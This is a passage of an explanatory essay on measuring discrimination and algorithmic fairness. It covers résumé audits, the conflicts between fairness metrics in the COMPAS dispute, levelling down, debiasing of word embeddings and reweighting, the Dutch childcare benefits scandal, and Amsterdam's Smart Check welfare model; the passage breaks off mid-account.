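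A common, narrower test counts only the direct effect of race as discrimination, meaning the effect that remains after adjusting for factors through which race may affect the outcome, such as qualifications. Hu argues in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020) that the result depends on which intermediate steps the researcher chooses to draw in the causal diagram.

Suppose white workers earn $5 an hour more than Black workers with the same training, and $3 of the gap arises because Black workers end up in lower-paid parts of the labour market.

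| Causal diagram | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Race → wages | $5 | None |
| Race → part of the labour market → wages, plus race → wages | $2 | $3 |

Two economists could agree on every cause and dollar amount and still report different amounts of discrimination, one $5 and the other $2. They would differ because the economist who draws the longer diagram has decided to treat the sorting of workers into different jobs as separate from discrimination.

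An analyst can nearly always add another step between race and the outcome in a causal diagram. Even when an openly prejudiced employer rejects a Black applicant out of distrust, the analyst could add distrust to the diagram and call the effect of race indirect. Once every step is included, no direct effect remains, so the analyst needs a theory of discrimination to decide where to stop.

*Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena* (Hu, 2026), a very rough workshop draft whose argument may change, considers a company that recruits through its employees' friends in a segregated society. An analyst has to decide whether the referrals are one of the ways race affects hiring or a separate factor to hold constant. Hu also worries, on democratic grounds, that if causal experts go first, their views about fairness will shape the findings before anyone else can debate them. This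 concern seems fair for court cases in which few people can follow the statistics, but it is more a reason to make experts explain their causal diagrams in plain language than to exclude the diagrams.

### A name that signals race and gender

An employer who reads "Lakisha" will probably picture a Black woman, so the name conveys race and gender together. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave applicants of each race and sex their own phone lines so they could track callbacks for all four groups. The callback rates below are invented.

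| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | Emily: 12% | Greg: 10% |
| Black-sounding names | Lakisha: 6% | Jamal: 8% |

Being a woman raises the rate by two points among white applicants and lowers it by two among Black applicants. These effects cancel out in the averages, which are 9% for both women and men, so gender appears to make no difference. The race gap is six points among women and two among men, so a researcher who compared only Greg with Jamal would find a third of the gap between Emily and Lakisha.

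A statistician can describe this pattern as an interaction between race and gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the word "interaction" is misleading because it suggests two separate things that come together. They compare it to saying that the effect of reading the word "effect" comes from "e" interacting with "ffect". In their view, an employer reacts to a Black woman with the particular expectations they already have of Black women, rather than reacting separately to her gender and her race.

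Even if they are right, the table still shows that employers called Lakisha least often, which is the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* wanted to use. But it cannot show how much of the four-point gap between Lakisha and Greg is "due to race". Going from Greg to Jamal and then to Lakisha assigns two points to race and two to gender, while going through Emily instead assigns six points to race and minus two to gender.

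### Changing a signal of race

The philosopher Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, defends the résumé experiment while accepting that race is a social construct. Experimenters can learn about race by changing a signal of it, such as a name, without having to change anyone's race. This works because the signal reliably tracks race outside the experiment. Race affects the signal, which in turn affects the decision.

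Fine art is similar. Authentic paintings sell for far more than nearly identical forgeries, and the value people place on authenticity is entirely social. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. That would test the effect of authenticity, even though authenticity is more than a label and buyers can be wrong about it.

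Weinberger also separates detecting discrimination from explaining it. Dressing an ordinary person in a cape is a good way to test whether pedestrians treat Royals differently, though it won't show why Royals have privileges or whether they should. Courts also seem to need some test of this kind. Employers are generally allowed to reject people out of simple dislike, so a ban on racial discrimination is workable only if courts can tell rejections based on race from other rejections.

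The approach also applies beyond studies that use invented résumés. Grogger and Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. Under that assumption, darkness removes the signal of race without researchers having to change how drivers look.

This convincingly answers the claim that counterfactual tests cannot detect racial discrimination, at least for decisions made on paper. Weinberger admits that the answer works less well for decisions made in person. After the first presidential debate of 2016, researchers staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the real one, and some asked why he smiled so much. But a smile can mean something different on a man, so the actors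 had changed more than gender. When almost everything a person does can serve as a signal, an experimenter may be unable to tell which signals to change.

An applicant's qualifications can also hint at race, so even on a résumé the experimenter changes some signals and leaves others alone. Weinberger justifies leaving qualifications alone by arguing that people would not normally accuse an employer of discrimination for relying on them. This reasoning is sensible, but it is also a judgment about what counts as discrimination, which the constructivists said the test would need.

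### Race as a higher-level cause

A more recent reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), keeps race itself as a cause. It argues against treating names, universities and neighbourhoods only as signals of race, because race would then consist of little except looks and ancestry, a view constructivists reject.

They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson ball, the ball's being crimson caused the peck, and so did its being red. Redness is still a cause even though nobody can turn the ball blue and keep it crimson. That impossibility only means that "red" and "crimson" belong in separate causal models, one more detailed than the other.

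In the same way, Mossé and colleagues treat race as a summary of detailed facts about a person, which may include appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position. A rule called an alignment specifies which combinations of facts correspond to which race. The summary is good if it is causally consistent, meaning that changing the details and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then changing the summary. For example, "red" would be a poor summary of what made the bird peck if it pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet.

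An audit then relies on this equation, where "do" means setting something by intervention:

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂)).

The experiment measures the right-hand side, but researchers want to know the left-hand side. Mossé and colleagues name two assumptions that connect the experiment to a finding of discrimination.

- Changing the name has roughly the same effect as other changes that would alter a person's race. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, might have a quite different effect from replacing Greg with Jamal. Researchers can test this with further experiments.
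- The people being compared ought to receive similar treatment. A Jamal with exactly Greg's résumé may be unlike most real Jamals. An auditor can still argue that the two deserve the same chance, but needs a moral reason for saying so.

Mossé and colleagues aim to state the two assumptions precisely enough for people to challenge them, without claiming to have shown that either is true. This precision helps in disputes over gender. Suppose a man and a woman both attend job interviews in skirts. In an ordinary causal model, holding clothing constant implies that it is separate from gender, which is odd. The abstraction model lets researchers count clothing as part of gender and still hold it constant, as long as they say that the test compares women who follow gender norms with men who break them.

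Their other example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer fired a gay man. The Supreme Court majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, and evidence about the firing cannot show which one the law should use.

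The abstraction account is a good answer to the objection that "race caused the rejection" makes no sense. But it does not make the test neutral, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the comparison is partly a moral decision. Their position is therefore closer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's than their disagreement about causation suggests.

### What an audit establishes

Random assignment shows that the names changed how these employers responded to the same résumés. This finding doesn't depend on a theory of race, so it holds even if the constructivist objection is right.

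Calling a gap in callbacks racial discrimination requires both social knowledge and a moral premise. Hu observes that a gap between Katies and Claires would not be evidence of prejudice against Claires, because Claires are not a social group that people single out for bad treatment. The moral premise is that applicants with the same résumé should have the same chance of an interview. Hu accepts it, and agrees that employers wrong Jamal when they call back Greg but not him, though their résumés are the same. Because nearly everyone on all sides of this debate shares that value judgment, a positive audit result is about as close to neutral as a finding of discrimination can get.

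Finding no gap is much weaker evidence than finding one. An employer who calls back applicants named Emily and Lakisha equally often might still discriminate at the interview, or favour applicants from schools that few Black students attend. Mossé and colleagues add that an experiment can miss small differences that accumulate over a career. To conclude that an employer does not discriminate, a researcher would have to test every comparison that matters morally, and people disagree about which those are.

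An employer could not remove bias from its own hiring records by subtracting the 50% difference in callbacks. That figure is an average across many employers in two cities, and it covers only the first stage of hiring. It also doesn't account for any gaps that earlier discrimination left in a résumé.

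## Why fairness metrics conflict and what choosing one assumes

An audit needs matched applicants, but researchers cannot send matched defendants through a courtroom. People who check prediction software for bias therefore usually rely on fairness metrics, which compare the software's record across whole groups of real people. Common metrics can give conflicting results for the same software, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS.

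### Four metrics from one table

Suppose a county uses software to label defendants high or low risk, then records whom the police arrest again within two years. These are invented results for the 600 defendants in group A.

| | High risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| No new arrest | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Total | 350 | 250 | 600 |

The software labelled 140 people high risk who were not arrested again (false positives) and 90 people low risk who were (false negatives). Each standard fairness metric requires a quantity calculated from this table to be the same in every group.

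- Demographic parity compares the share of people who get each decision. Here the software labelled 350 of 600 people high risk, or 58%.
- Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, compare the mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the software labelled high risk (140 of 300, or 47%). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it labelled low risk (90 of 300, or 30%).
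- Predictive parity compares how often the high-risk label is right. This share, the positive predictive value, is 210 of 350, or 60%.
- Calibration applies the same idea to every score. If the software gives scores from 1 to 10, people who score 7 should have the same rate of new arrests whichever group they belong to.

The moral case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. The case for equal error rates is that people who behave alike should be treated alike. If two people from different groups both stay out of trouble, neither has done anything to deserve a higher score than the other.

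Demographic parity requires groups to share a benefit or burden in proportion to their size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for jobs and college places but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, note that even perfectly accurate software would fail it whenever base rates differed. A common version in American hiring is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the rule is a crude screen, which many computer scientists mistake for a legal test for discrimination.

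### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It counted any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets. The table below gives the results for defendants whose records covered the full two years.

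| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that this comparison ignored the different base rates, and that a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, says that ProPublica's errors led to "a false conclusion of racial bias". Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated by race.

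Some critics objected that ProPublica had set its cutoff too low. Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates was still large with a cutoff of 7 and also appeared among defendants with few previous offences. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk label. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the current charge reduced this to 1.7 times, though that adjustment also removes any part of the gap that earlier policing produced.

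ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that the mistake raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates in the table are probably too high. The mistake also affected the positive predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica's argument depended.

Both sides had their arithmetic right but disagreed about whether error rates or predictive values measured fairness. ProPublica's own tables contain both the unequal error rates and the similar predictive values.

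### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova showed that better software of the same kind could not have satisfied both sides. The proof links four quantities in any one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of people who have a new arrest.
- PPV is the positive predictive value.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest. The software correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of them high risk, which gives pN(1 − FNR) correct high-risk labels. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate. N cancels out, leaving

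FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the county also has 600 defendants in group B, whose base rate is 30%, compared with 50% for group A. The software has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups.

Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 ≈ 47%

Group B: (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 = 20%

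People in group A who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as people in group B who also stay out of trouble. The county can't close this gap without creating another one.

| Rates the county equalises | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | A 47%, B 20% | 30% in both | 60% in both |
| PPV and false positive rate | 20% in both | A 70%, B 30% | 60% in both |
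| Both error rates | 47% in both | 30% in both | A 60%, B 39% |

Compared with the first row, the second adds 120 false negatives in group A, and the third adds 112 false positives in group B. The COMPAS data allow a similar choice. Chouldechova calculates that matching the false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were rearrested. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to give up equal PPVs, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. Even a small difference in PPV would allow many more combinations of error rates.

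Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They require calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have a new arrest, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. Call these two averages x and y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x).

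With a base rate of 50%, y must equal 1 − x. With a base rate of 30%, y must equal three-sevenths of 1 − x. Both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the software predicts perfectly. The three conditions can therefore hold together only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three can be very nearly met only when the data are close to one of those two cases.

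### Which inequalities count as error

The mathematics takes the base rates of 50% and 30% as given, whatever caused the gap between them. The cause may be unequal policing, as it could be in the earlier arrest example, or group A may really commit more crime after decades of worse schools and fewer jobs. Chouldechova acknowledges that both sides' COMPAS figures could be misleading if police catch offenders in one group more often, and notes that US police were solving only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

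In the invented county, the software labels 350 people in group A and 210 in group B as high risk, although the groups are the same size. Subtracting the bias from this gap requires knowing how many of the 140 extra labels were due to bias, and the fairness metrics imply very different numbers.

| Metric | Extra labels accepted as reflecting base rates | Extra labels treated as error |
|---|---|---|
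| Predictive parity | 140 | 0 |
| Equal error rates, with group B's rates for both | 60 | 80 |
| Equal error rates, with group A's rates for both | 28 | 112 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 140 |

The second row applies group B's 20% false positive rate to group A. The software would then produce 60 false positives in group A instead of 140, and would label 270 people high risk. The two middle rows differ because the analyst has to decide whose rates are the standard, which is also why the unexplained pay gap changed with the choice of pay rule.

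Choosing a fairness metric means deciding which inequalities count as input and which as error. Under predictive parity, the whole difference in recorded arrests counts as a fact about the defendants. Equal error rates allow more high-risk labels in group A because more of its members have a new arrest, but do not allow a higher rate of mistakes. Under demographic parity, the decision should not pass on any of the difference.

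More records would not show which metric is right, because the disagreement is about responsibility. A judge could reasonably say that a bail hearing cannot repair a school system, and that the court has to respond to the risk the defendant poses. A defendant could reply that detention on those grounds makes people bear the consequences of the state's earlier neglect.

Base rates can also change in response to decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to obey a rule partly according to what they stand to gain or lose. In one example, changing those stakes brings both groups to a base rate of 50%, and the system can then meet all four of the paper's fairness criteria. In another, the base rates match only because compliance falls to 16% in both groups. These theoretical examples show that the conflict can sometimes be resolved,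 though equalizing base rates is not always an improvement.

### The case for weighing consequences

Defenders of measurement can welcome the theorems, because they show a choice that already existed. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result applies equally to human decision-makers. A judge who relies on instinct also has a false positive rate for each group, but nobody has calculated it. Chouldechova adds that statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do, and urges people to fix the tools instead of abandoning them over bad headlines. These are good reasons not to respond to the conflict between metrics by returning to unaided judgment.

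Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that designers should stop enforcing parity and compare the consequences of different policies. One example examines diabetes screening using data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. If doctors test everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they will test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. They would then fail to test some Asian patients at relatively high risk and test some white patients unnecessarily.

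Requiring equal false positive rates would cause the same problem. With the single cutoff, doctors would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain that these rates depend on everyone above the cutoff, including people far above it, while the fairness of a cutoff depends on how it treats people close to it. Two groups with different spreads of risk will almost always have different error rates, even if doctors apply the same standard to every patient.

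For similar reasons, they doubt that ignoring race or sex makes a prediction fair. A model without race underestimates diabetes risk for Asian patients, so a cutoff of 1.5% predicted risk corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for them and 1% for white patients. A score that ignores sex can also be calibrated by race and still overstate the risk for women. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men with the same score. ProPublica reports that Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

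The diabetes argument is convincing because the doctor and the patient want the same thing and there are enough tests for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say such agreement may be the exception. When a court detains someone, the defendant suffers most of the harm and any benefit goes to other people, so adding up the consequences means deciding how much each person's interests count.

College places are limited, and members of an admissions committee may disagree about how to balance diversity against academic preparation. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants to a college that could admit a quarter of them, and tested five causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness. For every policy that met one of these definitions, another policy would have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared.

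Counterfactual fairness allowed only a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. It is less restrictive if race changes everyone's test score by the same amount, as in the earlier example of a ten-point gap, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that to be rare. They also acknowledge that their general result for limited places does not extend to demographic parity or equal false positive rates. A committee that strongly values diversity might therefore fill its limited places using a policy that happens to satisfy demographic parity.

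Weighing consequences also requires good estimates of risk, which calibration does not guarantee. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants. It scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If white and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk areas.

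Where people broadly agree about what a good outcome is, this approach is better than enforcing parity. The admissions committee can see which policies are worse in every respect, but choosing among the rest still requires a value judgment about how much academic preparation to give up for more diversity.

### Levelling down

A system can satisfy a parity metric without helping anyone. The invented county equalised both error rates by wrongly labelling another 112 people in group B high risk, which did nothing for group A. Reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off is called levelling down.

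Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods tend to cause levelling down, which reduces inequality by making the better-off group worse off. A parity metric requires two groups' rates to match but does not specify at what level, so 0% in both groups would be as acceptable as 100%. Developers then usually choose the most accurate model that passes. Changing the model's least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and this usually raises the rate for the group that was doing worse and lowers it for the group that was doing better.

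Their main example is screening for lung cancer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system catches 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The hospital decides to treat more uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk, which raises their detection rate to 70% but leads to some unnecessary scans. If the hospital cannot raise that rate further without too many false alarms, it can still close the gap by telling some white patients that they are at low risk. It would then miss another 100 cancers for every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, without helping any Black patients.

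Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits closed the gap between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods made the system worse at finding true cases in every group. Developers can easily miss these declines because fairness reports often give only the difference between groups. If two groups' rates fell from 80% and 60% to 50% each, the report would show an improvement from a 20-point gap to zero.

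Some losses are unavoidable. If a company has ten jobs to fill, hiring more women means hiring fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that are not needed for anyone else's gain.

As part of a legal settlement over discrimination, Meta changed how it delivers certain adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) finds that the new system reduced the differences the settlement measured but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. The settlement's metrics did not prevent this because they set no minimum for the total number of people reached. In simulations of a similar platform, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that a parity rule could leave men worse off and women no better off. Requiring the platform to show the same total number of adverts as before solved this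 problem.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, which means setting a minimum rate that the system must reach for every group. A hospital that required its system to catch at least 70% of cancers in each group would improve results for Black patients and leave white patients' results unchanged. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) supports a similar distinction with a mathematical model. In the model, a decision-maker that gives more weight to closing the gap between groups may accept fewer people from the advantaged group. Under a "Rawlsian" rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off, no group's acceptance rate falls.

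Minimum rates prevent pointless harm, but someone has to choose the minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that there is no objective point at which catching more cancers stops being worth the extra false alarms.

### Choosing a metric in practice

Researchers now mostly accept the conflict and try to manage it. Wu and colleagues would let false negative rates differ between groups by a small tolerance, and then minimise a weighted total of errors. To set the weights, users must state how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In cancer screening, a missed case is usually far worse than a false alarm, but Wu and colleagues find the balance much harder to strike in criminal justice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends replacing fixed thresholds, such as the four-fifths rule, with statistical tests that account for the size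 of each group. This would make it easier to tell a real gap from chance, whichever metric an auditor had chosen.

Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of fairness metric to others. A 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would have required pretrial software to have equal error rates across groups. Wherever base rates differed, courts would have had to use labels that were more accurate for some groups than for others. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, and for many of these systems the duty starts in December 2027. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) says the Act does not specify how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to the companies that build the systems, the bodies that write technical standards and ultimately those who interpret discrimination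 law.

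## What bias-removal algorithms change and what remains

Once developers have chosen a fairness metric, they can alter the data, the training process or the final decisions until their system satisfies it. They often call this debiasing, and one of the best-known methods uses arithmetic subtraction.

### Subtracting gender from words

Many language programs represent each word by a list of numbers called a word embedding. A program learns these numbers from which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, so words with related meanings get similar numbers. The differences between these lists also carry meaning. For example, the difference between "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an embedding trained on Google News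 articles also produced the analogy in the paper's title.

They combined the differences within ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", into a single gender direction, g. To remove gender from a word with embedding w, they subtracted the part of w that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g)g.

Their embedding had 300 numbers per word, but the method works the same way with two. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), then w · g = 0.6 and

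w′ = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8).

The method then rescales the result to length one, which gives (0, 1). A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the embedding to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and asked ten people to judge each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the correction and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the corrected one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

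Someone still had to decide which words should keep their gender, as "queen" presumably should, and which should lose it, like "receptionist." Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help choose 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They call the choice subjective and mention "beard" and "rabbi" as awkward cases. They also accept that the link between men and programming might be a useful statistic for some purposes, but recommend the corrected embedding because software could amplify the stereotype. They were therefore aiming for a vocabulary without certain stereotypes rather than an accurate summary of how the news articles used words.

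### Finding gender after its removal

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether this method had really removed the gender information. They also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains an embedding from scratch and tries to confine gender to one number that users can then drop.

One test used the 500 words most associated with women and the 500 most associated with men in the original embedding. A program sorted the corrected versions of these words into two clusters without gender labels. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

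| Accuracy at recovering gender | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, subtraction method | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering, Zhao and colleagues' method | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, subtraction method | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier, Zhao and colleagues' method | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Most of the grouping survived because it depended on much more than the gender direction. After the correction, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In an example with three invented words, each word has three numbers. The first is its position along the gender direction, and the second might reflect how often it appears near words about looking after people.

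| Word | Before | After removing the first number and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
| Engineer | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

Sorting the corrected words by their second number still separates the two jobs associated with women from the one associated with men. With hundreds of dimensions, this kind of separation can be possible even if each clue is weak. If 300 independent clues were each right 55% of the time, a majority vote among them would be right about 96% of the time, and deleting one clue would make almost no difference.

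A program that screens job applications could learn from these clues to prefer men, even if it never used a word like "he". That is Gonen and Goldberg's main worry, and a good reason not to treat a corrected embedding as safe for hiring. But their tests do not show that all the remaining information is bias. The words "nurse" and "caregiver" should have similar embeddings because both describe people who look after others. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this difficulty with "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both associated with men but are also related in meaning. Removing everything that helps to predict gender would also remove part of what the words mean, and the text doesn't show how to separate that meaning from the bias.

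### Reweighting, training constraints and cutoffs

Other methods leave the contents of each record alone but change how much it counts. Reweighting gives every combination of group and outcome the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome),

where the top line is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom line is how common it actually is. Suppose an employer's records cover 100 past applicants, of whom 40 belong to group B. Half of all applicants were hired, but only ten of those hired came from group B.

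| | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Group A, rejected | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Group B, hired | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Group B, rejected | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |

Each hired applicant from group B now counts twice, and in the weighted records the employer hired half of each group. The formula imposes equal base rates, whatever the true rates were. If the groups were equally qualified and the employer was prejudiced, this is a reasonable repair, though Blum and Stangl showed that even then it recovers the best decisions only under particular conditions. If group B had fewer qualified applicants because its schools were worse, the weighted records describe a world without that disadvantage. An employer might still want to train a model on them, but the reason would have to come from outside the records.

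The weights also don't account for differences within group B. Suppose the employer hired eight of the group's 20 men and two of its 20 women. After reweighting, the hiring rate for the whole group is 50%, as the formula intends, but it is 67% for the men and 25% for the women. The employer could treat the women as a separate group, but each of the two it hired would then get a weight of five, and the model would learn about successful women in group B from two people counted as ten.

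A developer can instead add a fairness constraint during training, by having the model minimise

error rate + λ × gap between groups,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model makes 10% errors with a 20-point gap and another makes 12% errors with a 5-point gap. If λ is 0.1, the first model wins, with a score of 12 against 12.5. If λ is 0.2, the second wins, with 13 against 14. The developer has to choose λ as well as the gap.

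The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cutoff, as in the diabetes screening example. This makes the adjustment easy to see and reverse. But the organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision, and must defend treating people with the same score differently.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. One of the model's dozens of indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which officials had included based on the results of earlier checks. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses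 of nationality data.

According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority investigated selected parents harshly and suspended their benefits. The civil servants who reviewed the cases did not know why the model had given a high score. Some families lost their homes. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

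The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. On average, parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

The tax authority stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, which ended one form of unequal treatment. Amnesty wants governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in all such risk scores. But a model can still treat nationalities differently without that information, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair alternative.

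### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city consulted outside experts, chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave journalists several versions of the model. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

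The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that obtained detailed results from the city, notes that the labels depended on subjective judgments by staff. The first version gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
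| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The city chose the second row as its definition of fairness, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That aim is humane, but the measure doesn't account for how many applicants in each group had something to investigate. The figures imply that the share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, in the judgment of the city's staff. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

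When the city tested the first version on recent applications, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then reweighted its training data. Among applicants who had something to investigate, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among applicants who had nothing to investigate. This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure.

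In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications.

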